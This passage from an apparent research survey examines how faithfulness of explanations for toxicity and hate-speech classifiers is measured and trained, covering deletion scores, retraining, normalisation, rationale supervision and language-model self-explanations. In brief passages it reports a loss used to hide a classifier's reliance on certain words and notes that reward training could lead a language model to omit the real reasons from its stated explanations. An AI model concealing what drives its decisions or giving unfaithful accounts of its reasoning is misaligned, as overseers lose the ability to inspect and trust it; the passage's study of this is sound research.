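Log-odds scoring removes the ceiling at 1 but not the difference in scale. In the "idiot" example, the log-odds fall by 4 in the original classifier and by 8 in the doubled one. Temperature scaling removes that difference by dividing all of a model's log-odds by one number, chosen on held-out texts so that the probabilities match how often the model is right. The two classifiers would then have identical probabilities and scores. But the held-out texts have no words removed, so temperature scaling doesn't ensure that the probabilities are sensible when words are missing.

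### Texts with missing words

Deleting "idiot" from the invented comment used earlier leaves "You are an and nobody wants you here". Classifiers rarely see such text in training, and two models can react to it differently for reasons unrelated to the word "idiot".

Faithfulness scores depend even on the method of removing words. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* compared deleting words with replacing them with a placeholder, on a task of judging how two sentences relate. Switching from deletion to placeholders lowered Kernel SHAP's comprehensiveness from 0.658 to 0.584 but raised the score for randomly chosen words from 0.195 to 0.297. Random words therefore reached 30% of Kernel SHAP's score with deletion but 51% with placeholders, apparently because the placeholder itself disturbed the model.

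Some models learned to handle a placeholder during pretraining and others didn't. GPT-2 has no placeholder, so a comparison that includes it must use a substitute for that model, which may cause part of any gap in scores.

One way to keep the text almost intact is to remove only one token at a time, as Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022) propose in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*. Their score measures whether the probability moves in the direction the attribution predicts, and gives more weight to highly ranked tokens. But if a text contains two insults and either is enough for the label, removing one at a time doesn't change the probability, and a correct explanation scores 0. Mylonas and colleagues support their score by showing that it correlates with agreement with human rationales, which is evidence about plausibility more than faithfulness.

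*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes another approach, called soft scores. A network represents each word as a list of numbers. Soft comprehensiveness randomly sets some of those numbers to zero, more of them for words with high attributions, while soft sufficiency zeroes more for words with low attributions. Every word can remain partly present, so the input should be closer to normal text, though partly erased words are unusual too. Hard and soft scores can rank the same classifiers in opposite orders.

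### Retraining after removal

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) explains that ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", removes the highest-ranked parts of the inputs, trains a new model on what is left and measures the new model's accuracy. Retraining gets the model used to inputs with missing parts. If accuracy still drops a lot, the removed parts carried information about the label.

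The gaps left by the removed words can reveal the correct label. Suppose an explanation method marks one word in most offensive comments and five in most harmless ones. The retrained model could learn to count the gaps, and its accuracy would stay high however important the removed words were. ROAR also requires training a new model for every explanation method, which takes a lot of computation.

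ROAR is also hard to use for comparing classifiers because the retrained model is not the one the explanation describes. If a comment contains two insults and the original classifier used only the first, the retrained one can learn to use the second. ROAR would then make it seem that the first insult hardly mattered. The task can be done without that insult, but the original classifier relied on it.

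Zheng and colleagues propose F-Fidelity to avoid the leak:

1. Copy the classifier and train the copy a little further on inputs with random parts removed.
2. Take the rationale from the explanation of the original classifier.
3. Remove a random part of that rationale, never more than the copy saw removed in training.
4. Measure how much the copy's accuracy falls, and repeat the test with parts from outside the rationale.

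Because the training removes parts at random, the gaps carry no information about the label, and one copy serves for every explanation method.

To test whether such scores rank explanations correctly, Zheng and colleagues took a good explanation and mixed in increasing amounts of random noise. A sound score should rank the noisier versions lower. On one image dataset, ROAR and plain deletion both ranked one method's explanations largely backwards when the most important parts were removed. The main text experiments, on film-review sentences and yes/no questions, left ROAR out. In these, plain deletion ranked the explanations almost perfectly, so F-Fidelity had little room to improve on it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that simpler scores are preferable where models tolerate missing input, as many text models do.

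That helps when ranking explanations of one text classifier, since every explanation is tested on the same model. It doesn't help when ranking classifiers, because a model's tolerance of missing words directly lowers its scores. F-Fidelity might help if researchers trained copies of both classifiers on text with the same random gaps, but Zheng and colleagues used it only to rank explanations, and the scores would apply to the copies rather than the original classifiers.

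### Rationale length

Longer rationales get higher comprehensiveness scores simply because they include more words. If a 20-word comment contains one insult, and only deleting the insult lowers the predicted probability, by 0.80, then a rationale of *k* randomly chosen words includes the insult with probability *k*/20 and has an expected comprehensiveness of 0.04*k*. In the Portuguese comparison by Salles and colleagues, SHAP marked an average of 10.0 words for one model and 7.3 for another. Random rationales of those lengths would score 0.40 and 0.29 on average in the example, a gap of 0.11 due to length alone.

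*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares explanations made of single words, word pairs or longer spans by removing the same number of distinct tokens for each type. It also includes a baseline that removes the same number of tokens at random. This design also works for comparing models if the amount removed is counted in whole words, because models split words into tokens differently.

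Soft scores have a less visible version of the problem, because a method that gives high scores to many words erases more of the text than one that gives high scores to a few. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that this can unfairly penalise some methods, and corrects the scores for the amount of information each method is expected to remove.

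### The challenge from *Faithful to Whom?*

The most direct argument against ranking classifiers by these scores comes from Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Faithful to Whom?*. They took existing BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for four tasks and explained 200 texts per classifier with integrated gradients. They then replaced tokens with a marker for an unknown word, most important first, until the label changed. If text *k* has *Nₖ* tokens and its label changes after *Cₖ* replacements, the score over *K* texts is

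$$\text{fidelity}=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{C_k}{N_k}$$

A higher score means that the label changed sooner. A text whose label never changes contributes 0, the worst possible value.

| Dataset | Macro-F1 (BERT / RoBERTa) | Fidelity (BERT / RoBERTa) | Label never changed (BERT / RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.910 / 0.920 | 0.491 / 0.455 | 35% / 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.903 / 0.907 | 0.304 / 0.118 | 9% / 86% |
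| Civil Comments (online comments) | 0.836 / 0.830 | 0.103 / 0.050 | 88% / 94% |
| Tweets on climate change | 0.650 / 0.746 | 0.678 / 0.722 | 5.5% / 14% |

The model with the better macro-F1 has the better fidelity on two of the four datasets. On Wikipedia comments, the two models classify almost equally well, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. About 91% of those comments are not toxic, and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. RoBERTa usually kept the label "not toxic", correctly, and its fidelity score was 0 each time it did.

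The whole gap comes from comments whose label didn't change. Averaged over only the comments whose label changed, fidelity is about 0.84 for RoBERTa (0.118 divided by 0.14) and 0.33 for BERT (0.304 divided by 0.91), which reverses the order. The two averages cover different comments, so they don't show that RoBERTa's explanations are better.

Crothers and colleagues also give an example where the explanation looks right but the test fails. A classifier labels "The beautiful images and solemn words" as positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowers its confidence to 72%. Replacing "The" and "and" as well raises it to 95%, although the only original word left is "words". A score based on replacing three words would show a fall of 0.27, and one based on replacing five would show a fall of 0.04.

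To see why the models react differently, Crothers and colleagues compared the networks' internal representations of damaged texts with the average for normal texts. Replacing more tokens moved the representations further from this average, but they moved less in RoBERTa than in BERT on all four datasets. In short film-review sentences, replacing just two tokens moved the representations far outside the region of normal texts.

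The last experiment tested adversarial training, which means training a classifier on texts altered to fool it. Earlier small-scale work had found that this raised faithfulness scores, and had suggested that RoBERTa might be less interpretable than BERT. Crothers and colleagues trained 32 classifiers, one for each combination of two architectures, four datasets and four kinds of attack. They found no consistent effect across datasets. On altered texts, fidelity fell in 19 of the 32 cases. On normal texts it rose in 23, including all 16 classifiers of toxic comments, and some of these increases were large. BERT's fidelity on Civil Comments rose from 0.103 to 0.805 after training on one kind of attack. On film reviews and climate tweets it moved by less than 0.05 in either direction.

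The increases in fidelity for toxic comments deserve more attention than the paper gives them. Attackers often disguise toxic comments as harmless ones, so a classifier trained on such attacks may learn to treat garbled text as a sign of toxicity. Replacing words in a harmless comment would then quickly change its label and raise fidelity, even if the explanations were no better. Nobody has tested this, but it fits the argument that fidelity measures how a classifier reacts to damaged text.

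Crothers and colleagues conclude that comparing classifiers by masking-based scores is generally unprincipled, even when their architectures are the same or similar. They accept using these scores to compare explanations of a single model, but when comparing models, they would treat the scores as a measure of robustness to missing words.

### What normalised scores can fix

A year later, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, identified another reason for the gaps and proposed a correction. They remove words one by one, from most to least important, and average the fall in output over all the steps. Take two models that add up weights for four words:

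| Model | Weights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The weights are the exact attributions, so both models have perfect explanations. The second model still scores better on both measures because it depends mostly on one word. If BERTimbau relies on more words than DistilBERTimbau, its lower comprehensiveness in the Portuguese study could have the same cause.

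The correction compares each score with the best and worst that any ordering of the words could achieve for that model and text:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible}-\text{lowest possible}}$$

Both models in the table then get a perfect 1 for comprehensiveness. Finding the exact limits requires trying every possible ordering of the words, and a 12-word text has 479 million orderings. Edin and colleagues therefore use a search that keeps only the most promising partial orderings. The search takes about a minute for a 100-token text with BERT, and about ten minutes for 512 tokens.

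The limits varied widely between real models. On short reviews of businesses, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared models without correcting for this difference.

Normalising changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of explanation methods, but the size of the change depended on the dataset and the metric. For comprehensiveness, Kendall's rank correlation between the model rankings before and after normalising was between 0.87 and 0.93 on three sets of reviews, so those rankings mostly stayed the same. On news topics it was only 0.25. Rankings by sufficiency changed more on the reviews, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.72.

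Real differences between models seem to remain after the correction. On longer reviews, the best explanation method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT classifier and 0.44 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa processes text in a way that violates the assumptions of current methods, such as the assumption that each word contributes independently.

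A normalised score still needs a random baseline, because a random ordering scores differently on different models. It averages 0.50 for the two adding models above. Edin and colleagues also describe a model that needs only one word from each of two pairs, where random orderings average 0.33, and another that needs both words of each pair, where they average 0.67. Their eight explanation methods don't include a random ordering, so it is unclear whether RoBERTa's 0.44 is above chance, or by how much.

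Normalisation thus answers part of the challenge from *Faithful to Whom?*. It corrects for the number of words a model relies on and, to a large extent, for the model's confidence. It doesn't correct for the damaged texts being unnatural, because its limits come from those same texts.

Another option is a score that checks the sizes of the attributions. Shanklin and colleagues compare comprehensiveness and sufficiency with one such score, infidelity, which is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual change in the model's output. Both adding models get a perfect 0 on infidelity, with no search for limits. But infidelity depends on the scale of the output, so models still need comparable probabilities.

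### Decisions with known reasons

The best way to check any of these scores is to use decisions whose true reason is known in advance. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* created such decisions by instructing models to classify a routine medical note as needing immediate care if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". Without the instruction, the models gave "immediate" a probability below 0.02. The smallest model followed the instruction in only 34% of cases and the larger ones in 88% to 97%, so the audit tested explanations only in cases where the model had followed it.

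| Rule | Code words found, one-word deletion | Code words found, LIME | Code words found, Kernel SHAP | Comprehensiveness, Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.731 |
| Either of two words | 71% | 89% | 100% | 0.722 |
| Any of three words | 64% | 57% | 100% | 0.618 |
| Both of two words | 100% | 98% | 100% | 0.684 |

Comprehensiveness ranks the methods well. When any one of three words was enough to decide the label, Kernel SHAP found all three and scored 0.618, while the other two methods missed more than a third of them and scored about 0.44. But Kernel SHAP's comprehensiveness ranged from 0.618 to 0.731 across the rules, even though it ranked the right words highest under every one. Two classifiers that followed different rules could therefore differ by about 0.11 with equally correct explanations. The texts and the mix of models also varied a little between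 the rows, so the rule may not account for the whole range.

Planted rules are much simpler than the reasons behind most moderation decisions. A method that finds "velvet" may still fail on sarcasm, so passing this test is necessary but doesn't prove that the method is faithful on real comments.

### What a fair comparison should report

A gap between two models' scores also has to be larger than the variation between training runs. Suppose researchers train five copies of each model, and comprehensiveness has a standard deviation of 0.05 across the copies of each. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of about 0.03, so it must reach about 0.07 to be significant at the 5% level.

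At a minimum, a comparison of how faithfully two classifiers can be explained should report:

- accuracy and macro-F1 on the same test texts, and how well the probabilities match accuracy, with temperature scaling if they don't;
- comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the same explanation method, the same texts and the same way of removing words, at several fixed lengths counted in whole words;
- both scores in probability and in log-odds, separately for each label, because harmless comments tend to stay harmless when words disappear;
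- the scores for random words, calculated for each model at the same lengths;
- normalised scores, at least on a sample of texts short enough to search;
- the average and spread over several training runs of each model;
- the share of planted trigger words that the explanation method finds in each model.

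## Can training make a classifier both accurate and faithfully explained?

Researchers can use human rationales for training as well as evaluation. Published results suggest that training on them reduces neural classifiers' accuracy little or not at all and makes their explanations more like people's. The evidence that the explanations also become more faithful is weaker, because sufficiency usually improves but comprehensiveness often doesn't.

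### A second term in the loss

A classifier normally learns by minimising −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct label. Rationale supervision adds a second term, which grows as the model's attention or attributions move away from the words that people marked. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, use

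$$L=-\ln p+\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-r_i)^2$$

where *n* is the number of tokens, *aᵢ* is the attention on token *i*, and *rᵢ* is 1 if annotators marked that token and 0 if they didn't. The second term applies only to offensive or hateful posts with a rationale. The weight α controls how much matching the highlights counts relative to getting the label right. At α = 0, training ignores the highlights.

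For a ten-token comment with three marked tokens, equal attention on all ten gives a second term of 0.25. Because the attention weights sum to one, the lowest possible value is 0.13, with a third of the attention on each marked token. With α = 10, the value that Eilertsen and colleagues chose, moving from equal attention to this arrangement lowers the loss by 1.17. That is slightly more than the 1.10 gained by raising the probability of the correct label from 0.3 to 0.9.

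This loss doesn't measure whether the decision depends on the marked words. Its second term covers only one of the 144 attention heads (separate sets of attention weights) in the standard BERT model, so the other 143 can still attend to any word. Pruthi and colleagues used the same kind of loss term to hide a classifier's reliance on certain words. Rationale supervision therefore trains for plausibility, and researchers have to measure any gain in faithfulness separately.

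### The frontier between accuracy and plausibility

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, left attention alone and changed what the model reads. Their second loss uses the marked words of a text by themselves, along with random selections of words from the same text. It falls when the model gives the correct label a higher score on the marked words than on the random ones. The full loss is

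$$L=w_1L_{\text{label}}+w_2L_{\text{rationale}},\qquad w_1+w_2=1$$

Each choice of weights produces one model. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model is at least as good on both goals and better on one, and the Pareto-optimal models form the frontier. Resck and colleagues used an algorithm called NISE to choose weights for 30 models that would cover the frontier well. They trained only the final classification layer at this stage, so the 30 runs took little compute.

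They measured plausibility by AUPRC, which is 1 if an explanation ranks every marked word above every unmarked one. For DistilBERT on HateXplain without the "offensive" class, the most plausible model gained 1.1 points of AUPRC, and its accuracy fell 0.8 points from 84.8%. Among explanations that were not already perfect, the AUPRC gain was 3.3 points.

The study covered three types of model on three datasets. In eight of the nine combinations, the chosen model's accuracy was between 0.8 points lower and 0.6 points higher than the original's. The exception was a logistic regression on HateXplain, which gained 7.0 points of AUPRC but lost 9.4 points of accuracy. Accuracy rose in five of the nine cases, so a conflict between the two training losses doesn't always reduce accuracy on new texts. But the researchers picked these models by hand from plots of test results, so the real effect on accuracy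 is probably somewhat worse.

LIME's sufficiency improved in seven cases, by up to 0.40, while its comprehensiveness fell in six, by up to 0.10. Part of the improvement in sufficiency is expected because the second loss trains the model on fragments that contain only the marked words, and sufficiency tests the model on similar fragments. A model can learn to be confident about fragments without relying more on those words in a full comment.

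Resck and colleagues also compared their method with the BERT model that Mathew and colleagues trained with rationales. Resck and colleagues' method had one point more AUPRC, about one point less accuracy and slightly better sufficiency, but its LIME comprehensiveness was 0.40, compared with 0.53 for the BERT model.

Jacovi and Goldberg object to pursuing plausibility at all, because an explanation designed to convince may misrepresent the model. Resck and colleagues reply that they train only the classifier, never the explanation method. This is a fair defence of their approach, since LIME's explanations can change only if the classifier responds differently to edited texts. The defence is weaker for methods that supervise attention and then present that attention as the explanation.

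### Supervised Rational Attention

Eilertsen and colleagues' method, Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), does this. They trained five copies with different random seeds and compared the averages with published results on HateXplain. The table shows the BERT-based models. Masked rationale prediction (MRP) first trains BERT to fill in hidden parts of the human rationales and then to classify. Token F1 measures agreement with people on individual tokens.

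| Model | Explanation | Accuracy | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRP | Attention | 0.704 | 0.504 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| BERT, trained with rationales | Attention | 0.698 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, trained with rationales | LIME | 0.698 | 0.452 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| SRA | Attention | 0.696 | 0.651 | 0.417 | −0.013 |
| BERT | Attention | 0.690 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
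| BERT | LIME | 0.690 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.008 |

SRA's accuracy is within a point of the best model's, and its explanations agree with human ones far more than any other model's do. The abstract's "2.4× better explainability" refers to a stricter measure of agreement, which counts an explanation as a match only if it overlaps enough with the human one. The abstract also calls the explanations more faithful, but the table supports this only for sufficiency. SRA's comprehensiveness is the lowest of the six rows, although SRA's differences from ordinary BERT are small compared with the possible variation between runs.

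As Eilertsen and colleagues raised α from 0 to 100, token F1 rose from 0.122 to 0.678, while macro-F1 stayed between 0.669 and 0.694 with no clear trend. Supervising any of the 12 heads in the same layer gave nearly the same results. If one of these heads had been central to the decision, forcing it to attend to different words should have affected performance more. So the supervised head may just reproduce the human rationale while the rest of the network classifies much as before. Measuring comprehensiveness at each α would have tested this, but the reported sweep covers only performance, fairness and agreement with people.

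On the Portuguese Instagram comments, SRA reached 90.7% accuracy and a token F1 of 0.745. Its comprehensiveness was 0.454, compared with 0.57 to 0.95 for LIME and SHAP explanations of models trained without rationales. Both the explanation method and the training differ in that comparison, so it can't show which one lowered the score.

The standard deviation of SRA's comprehensiveness across the five copies was 0.114. If other models vary as much, two single runs would have to differ by about 0.32 to be significantly different at the 5% level. Salles and colleagues found a slightly smaller gap, 0.29, between BERTimbau and mBERT. The best evidence for a conflict between accuracy and faithfulness therefore looks less secure, although SHAP scores for ordinary models may vary less than attention scores for supervised ones.

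Eilertsen and colleagues also reprint the Portuguese baselines from Salles and colleagues, but with different comprehensiveness figures for BERTimbau. They give 0.846 for SHAP and 0.909 for LIME, while Salles and colleagues reported 0.646 and 0.590. The comprehensiveness figures for the other three models match, so this is probably a copying error.

### Testing supervised models with LIME

A better test is to score the same architecture with LIME before and after rationale supervision, because LIME doesn't use the supervised attention. Rehman and colleagues did this for XLM-R and MuRIL in three languages. Their loss gives a weight of 0.3 to matching the human rationales and 0.7 to predicting the labels. They compute attention from the network's final representations, including the one that summarises the whole text, so the supervision may affect the decision more directly than in SRA.

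| Language | Model | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | XLM-R | 0.793 → 0.846 | 0.647 → 0.740 | 0.309 → 0.138 |
| Telugu | MuRIL | 0.860 → 0.874 | 0.668 → 0.697 | 0.129 → 0.080 |
| Hindi | XLM-R | 0.854 → 0.859 | 0.665 → 0.701 | 0.730 → 0.531 |
| Hindi | MuRIL | 0.827 → 0.836 | 0.559 → 0.689 | 0.552 → 0.494 |
| English | XLM-R | 0.822 → 0.835 | 0.650 → 0.745 | 0.124 → 0.056 |
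| English | MuRIL | 0.831 → 0.843 | 0.737 → 0.799 | 0.090 → 0.086 |

All three scores improve in all six comparisons. Greater confidence alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it would tend to worsen sufficiency. The Hindi MuRIL result also shows that faithfulness scores can improve with little change in plausibility. Comprehensiveness rose by 0.13, while LIME's token F1 against the human rationales rose by only 0.004.

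This is the best evidence so far that rationale supervision can improve faithfulness as well as plausibility, but it comes from one reported result per model. Some of the accuracy gains are also tiny, with each English gain amounting to about 12 comments.

Rehman and colleagues' complete system also adds words selected by the language model Llama 3.1 to the final explanation. Readers may like those words, but they are not evidence of what drove the classifier's decision, because a different model selected them.

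Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, used SRA's approach with words that annotators had marked as moral reasons. For BERTimbau on hate speech, accuracy rose from 90.3% to 91.1%, or about six more correct comments in a test set of 700. Token F1 rose from 0.846 to 0.896 and sufficiency improved from 0.066 to 0.043, but comprehensiveness worsened from 0.173 to 0.153. In the abstract, they present the better overlap with human words as "explanation faithfulness", which confuses agreement with annotators with faithfulness to the model.

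The same results show that a classifier's attention can overlap closely with people's choice of words even when the classifier has evidently learned almost nothing about the task. Multilingual BERT (mBERT) without supervision was right on only 53.4% of the comments, barely better than guessing on a balanced dataset. Its attention still had a token F1 of 0.883, higher than the 0.846 for the unsupervised BERTimbau, which was right 90.3% of the time. Deleting the words that mBERT's attention highlighted lowered its probability by only 0.011.

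### Hard and soft scores for the same models

Muscato and colleagues tested many ways of using human rationales, starting from MRP and SRA and varying the targets. A hard target marks each token as in or out, usually by majority vote. A union target includes every token that any annotator marked. A soft target gives each token a value between 0 and 1, which preserves disagreement. Annotators disagreed a lot, and the overlap between their highlights averaged only 0.35 on the English posts.

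They also computed hard faithfulness scores, which remove whole tokens, and soft ones, which shrink each token's representation according to its weight in the explanation. These weights are always attention weights. For a token with a weight of 0.8, soft comprehensiveness keeps 20% of the representation and soft sufficiency keeps 80%.

On the Portuguese comments, the nine best-performing configurations scored as follows:

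| Variant | Accuracy | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness (hard / soft) | Sufficiency (hard / soft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRP, soft targets, squared error | 0.918 | 0.466 | 0.190 / 0.553 | 0.258 / 0.130 |
| SRA, soft targets, KL divergence | 0.909 | 0.655 | 0.388 / 0.427 | 0.040 / 0.120 |
| SRA, hard targets | 0.904 | 0.745 | 0.454 / 0.430 | −0.036 / 0.108 |
| SRA, random targets | 0.904 | 0.535 | 0.268 / 0.533 | 0.073 / 0.095 |
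| MRP, hard targets | 0.902 | 0.552 | 0.158 / 0.123 | 0.046 / 0.284 |
| MRP, union targets | 0.899 | 0.479 | 0.218 / 0.606 | 0.204 / 0.082 |
| SRA, union targets | 0.897 | 0.556 | 0.259 / 0.539 | 0.080 / 0.097 |
| SRA, soft targets, cross-entropy | 0.896 | 0.322 | 0.142 / 0.554 | 0.289 / 0.110 |
| MRP, soft targets, cross-entropy | 0.714 | 0.521 | 0.299 / 0.459 | 0.115 / 0.085 |

Squared error, KL divergence and cross-entropy all measure how far a prediction is from its target. On hard scores, the most accurate variant looks far less faithfully explained than SRA with hard targets, which is only 1.4 points less accurate. On soft comprehensiveness, the most accurate variant leads by 0.553 to 0.430, but SRA stays slightly ahead on soft sufficiency.

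Muscato and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.01 between hard and soft comprehensiveness across the nine variants. One variant, MRP with hard targets, raises this figure by scoring badly on both. Without it, the correlation among the other eight is −0.86, so the variants that score best on one measure tend to score worst on the other. On the English posts, the correlation was 0.41.

The most likely reason is that the models spread their attention differently. On a sparseness index where 0 means equal weights and 1 means all the weight is on one token, the most accurate variant scores 0.067 and SRA with hard targets scores 0.979. Picking the top tokens from nearly equal weights is close to arbitrary, which would explain the most accurate variant's poor hard scores. Its good soft score may come from erasing more of the comment. If the weights are scaled so that the largest is 1, nearly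 equal weights erase almost everything, and the prediction will probably change regardless of which tokens the model relied on. This is a guess, because the paper's definition requires only that weights lie between 0 and 1. Still, the soft score is not good evidence that the most accurate variant has the better explanation.

The comparison of hard explanation scores also has problems. SRA's scores match those of Eilertsen and colleagues to three decimal places in both languages, so they appear to be the published five-run averages, while the new variants use a single seed. If the most accurate variant's comprehensiveness varies as much between runs as SRA's did, its deficit of 0.264 is only about two standard errors, which is not quite significant when the spread is estimated from five runs.

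No single training recipe is best on every dataset. On the English posts, MRP with hard targets ties for the highest accuracy and has the best comprehensiveness, at 0.479 on the hard version and 0.652 on the soft version. On the Portuguese comments, its comprehensiveness ranks eighth of nine on the hard version and last on the soft version.

### What fairness training does to explanations

Some teams add a second loss to make a classifier treat groups of people more equally. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tests whether this changes how faithful the explanations are. The researchers trained a legal version of BERT to predict which human-rights articles were at issue in cases before the European Court of Human Rights. Their extra loss pushes apart the network's representations of opposite words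 about warmth and competence, two qualities that shape many stereotypes.

Over five seeds, macro-F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.656, within the normal variation, and the differences between demographic groups hardly changed. But SHAP's sufficiency got worse in every seed, while its comprehensiveness barely changed. Keeping only the top 1% of tokens changed the predicted probability by 0.129 in the ordinary model and 0.160 in the fairness-trained one, and keeping the top 10% changed it by 0.128 and 0.180. El Kacemi and colleagues contrast the sufficiency result with earlier work by Brandl and colleagues, in which five fairness methods left sufficiency almost unchanged on the same court's cases.

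They then repeated the training with the word pairs shuffled, so that the loss was no longer related to stereotypes. Sufficiency worsened by about the same amount, so the damage came from adding a loss of this form rather than from making the model fairer, which the original loss hadn't done.

The extra loss may have changed how the model reacts to a document that is almost entirely masked, rather than damaged the explanations. In the ordinary model, keeping ten times as many tokens improved sufficiency by only 0.001, which suggests that the score mostly reflects this reaction.

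Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, studied plausibility instead. They trained RoBERTa on HateXplain to predict both the labels and the human rationales. They also added an adversary, a second classifier that tries to guess the targeted group from RoBERTa's representation, and trained RoBERTa to make that guess difficult.

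| Training | Accuracy | AUPRC (gradients / SHAP) | Largest gap between groups (gradients / SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.748 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.058 / 0.049 |
| With rationales | 0.756 | 0.58 / 0.50 | 0.052 / 0.043 |
| With adversary | 0.759 | 0.56 / 0.49 | 0.036 / 0.028 |
| With both | 0.763 | 0.59 / 0.52 | 0.030 / 0.020 |

Rationales improved agreement with people the most, and the adversary did the most to make that agreement more equal across the groups that posts target. Talukdar and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, and they warn against inferring it from plausibility. The accuracy gain is also uncertain, because they report ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy as 0.748 in one table and 0.692 in another.

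### The cost in accuracy and the gain in faithfulness

The next table shows the change after adding rationale supervision to a comparable model. Where a study has several comparisons, the figures are medians. The studies by Resck and colleagues and by Talukdar and colleagues measure plausibility with AUPRC, and the others use token F1.

| Study | Comparisons | Accuracy (points) | Plausibility | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
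|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resck and colleagues | 9 | +0.1 | +0.01 | −0.02 | better by 0.06 |
| Eilertsen and colleagues, English | 1 | +0.6 | +0.15 | −0.03 | better by 0.07 |
| Rehman and colleagues | 6 | +1.3 | +0.02 | +0.08 | better by 0.06 |
| Vargas and colleagues, BERTimbau | 1 | +0.9 | +0.05 | −0.02 | better by 0.02 |
| Talukdar and colleagues | 1 | +0.8 | +0.03 | not measured | not measured |

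For neural classifiers, accuracy falls by at most about one point in these comparisons, and more often rises slightly. SRA's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so most of these changes could be due to chance. Having to pay people to mark the words is a bigger drawback than the lost accuracy.

Agreement with people improves in every row, as expected, because the training rewards it. Sufficiency also improves wherever researchers measured it, but comprehensiveness rises only in Rehman and colleagues' study. A model could produce this pattern by becoming more confident on short fragments of marked words, without depending on those words any more than before. Most of the demonstrated gain is therefore in plausibility, with one promising but unreplicated result for faithfulness.

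Shuffling the human rationales, as El Kacemi and colleagues shuffled their word pairs, would show how much of any gain comes from the rationales themselves. Muscato and colleagues' random targets probably don't provide this control. On the English posts, the model trained on them reached a token F1 of 0.635 against human highlights, close to the 0.651 of the model trained on the majority's choices. Such a high score would be very unlikely unless the random tokens came largely from words that annotators had already marked.

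## What changes when the classifier is a language model that explains itself?

A large language model can classify texts without training on the task if the prompt describes the categories. It can also state its reasons in ordinary words, without LIME or SHAP. But the model generates these reasons as further text, and they may not describe what produced the label. Recent tests suggest that these self-explanations do carry information about a model's behaviour. The smallest models give the least faithful explanations, but among the rest, more accurate models are not consistently more faithful.

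### Why the stated reasons can differ from the real ones

A language model generates text one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token from all the text before it. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Explanations for Hate Speech Classification in Portuguese*, Carvalho, Gonçalo Oliveira and Silva (2026) used one prompt for the label and another for the explanation. In the labelling prompt, they asked whether a comment is offensive and told the model to answer with the category alone. In the explanation prompt, they gave the model the comment and the label, and asked which words "justify" that label, most important first.

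The explanation prompt contains no record of how the label was computed, and it would be identical if another classifier had chosen the same label. The model reads the comment again and lists words that fit the label, so the list can be plausible even if it doesn't faithfully reflect how the label was chosen.

If a model is asked for a label and then an explanation in the same conversation, it can draw on its internal representations from the labelling step, which contain some information about the decision. The model may not use this information, because training mostly rewards coherent and helpful text. If the model has to explain before it answers, the label can depend on the explanation, but asking for the explanation may change the decision. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give this possible change as one reason to doubt self-explanations.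 They also argue that models have no access to the process that generates their outputs and may produce coherent rationales for wrong answers.

Training may also distort a language model's explanations of hate speech. Developers often train language models with reward models, which score the quality of an output. *HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose reward models gave lower scores to explanations of offensive posts when the explanations drew on more information about the stereotype involved. A model trained on such scores could learn to leave the offensive part out of its stated reasons.

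### Measuring faithfulness from labels alone

Comprehensiveness measures how much the probability of the predicted label falls when the rationale is deleted, but a prompted model often returns only the label. Some services also report token probabilities, but many don't. With only the label, a fall in the probability of "offensive" from 0.95 to 0.55 seems to be no effect, because the label stays the same. A much smaller fall, from 0.55 to 0.45, seems to be a large effect because it changes the label.

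Asking the model how confident it is doesn't reliably solve this problem. In September 2026, Wang and Song asked four language models to give a confidence between 0 and 1 with each hate-speech label (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 2026). GLM-5.3-Flash usually gave lower confidence when its label was wrong, but MiniMax M3.1 Flash gave a confidence of at least 0.9 with 84% of its wrong labels. So a fall in stated confidence would mean different things for different models.

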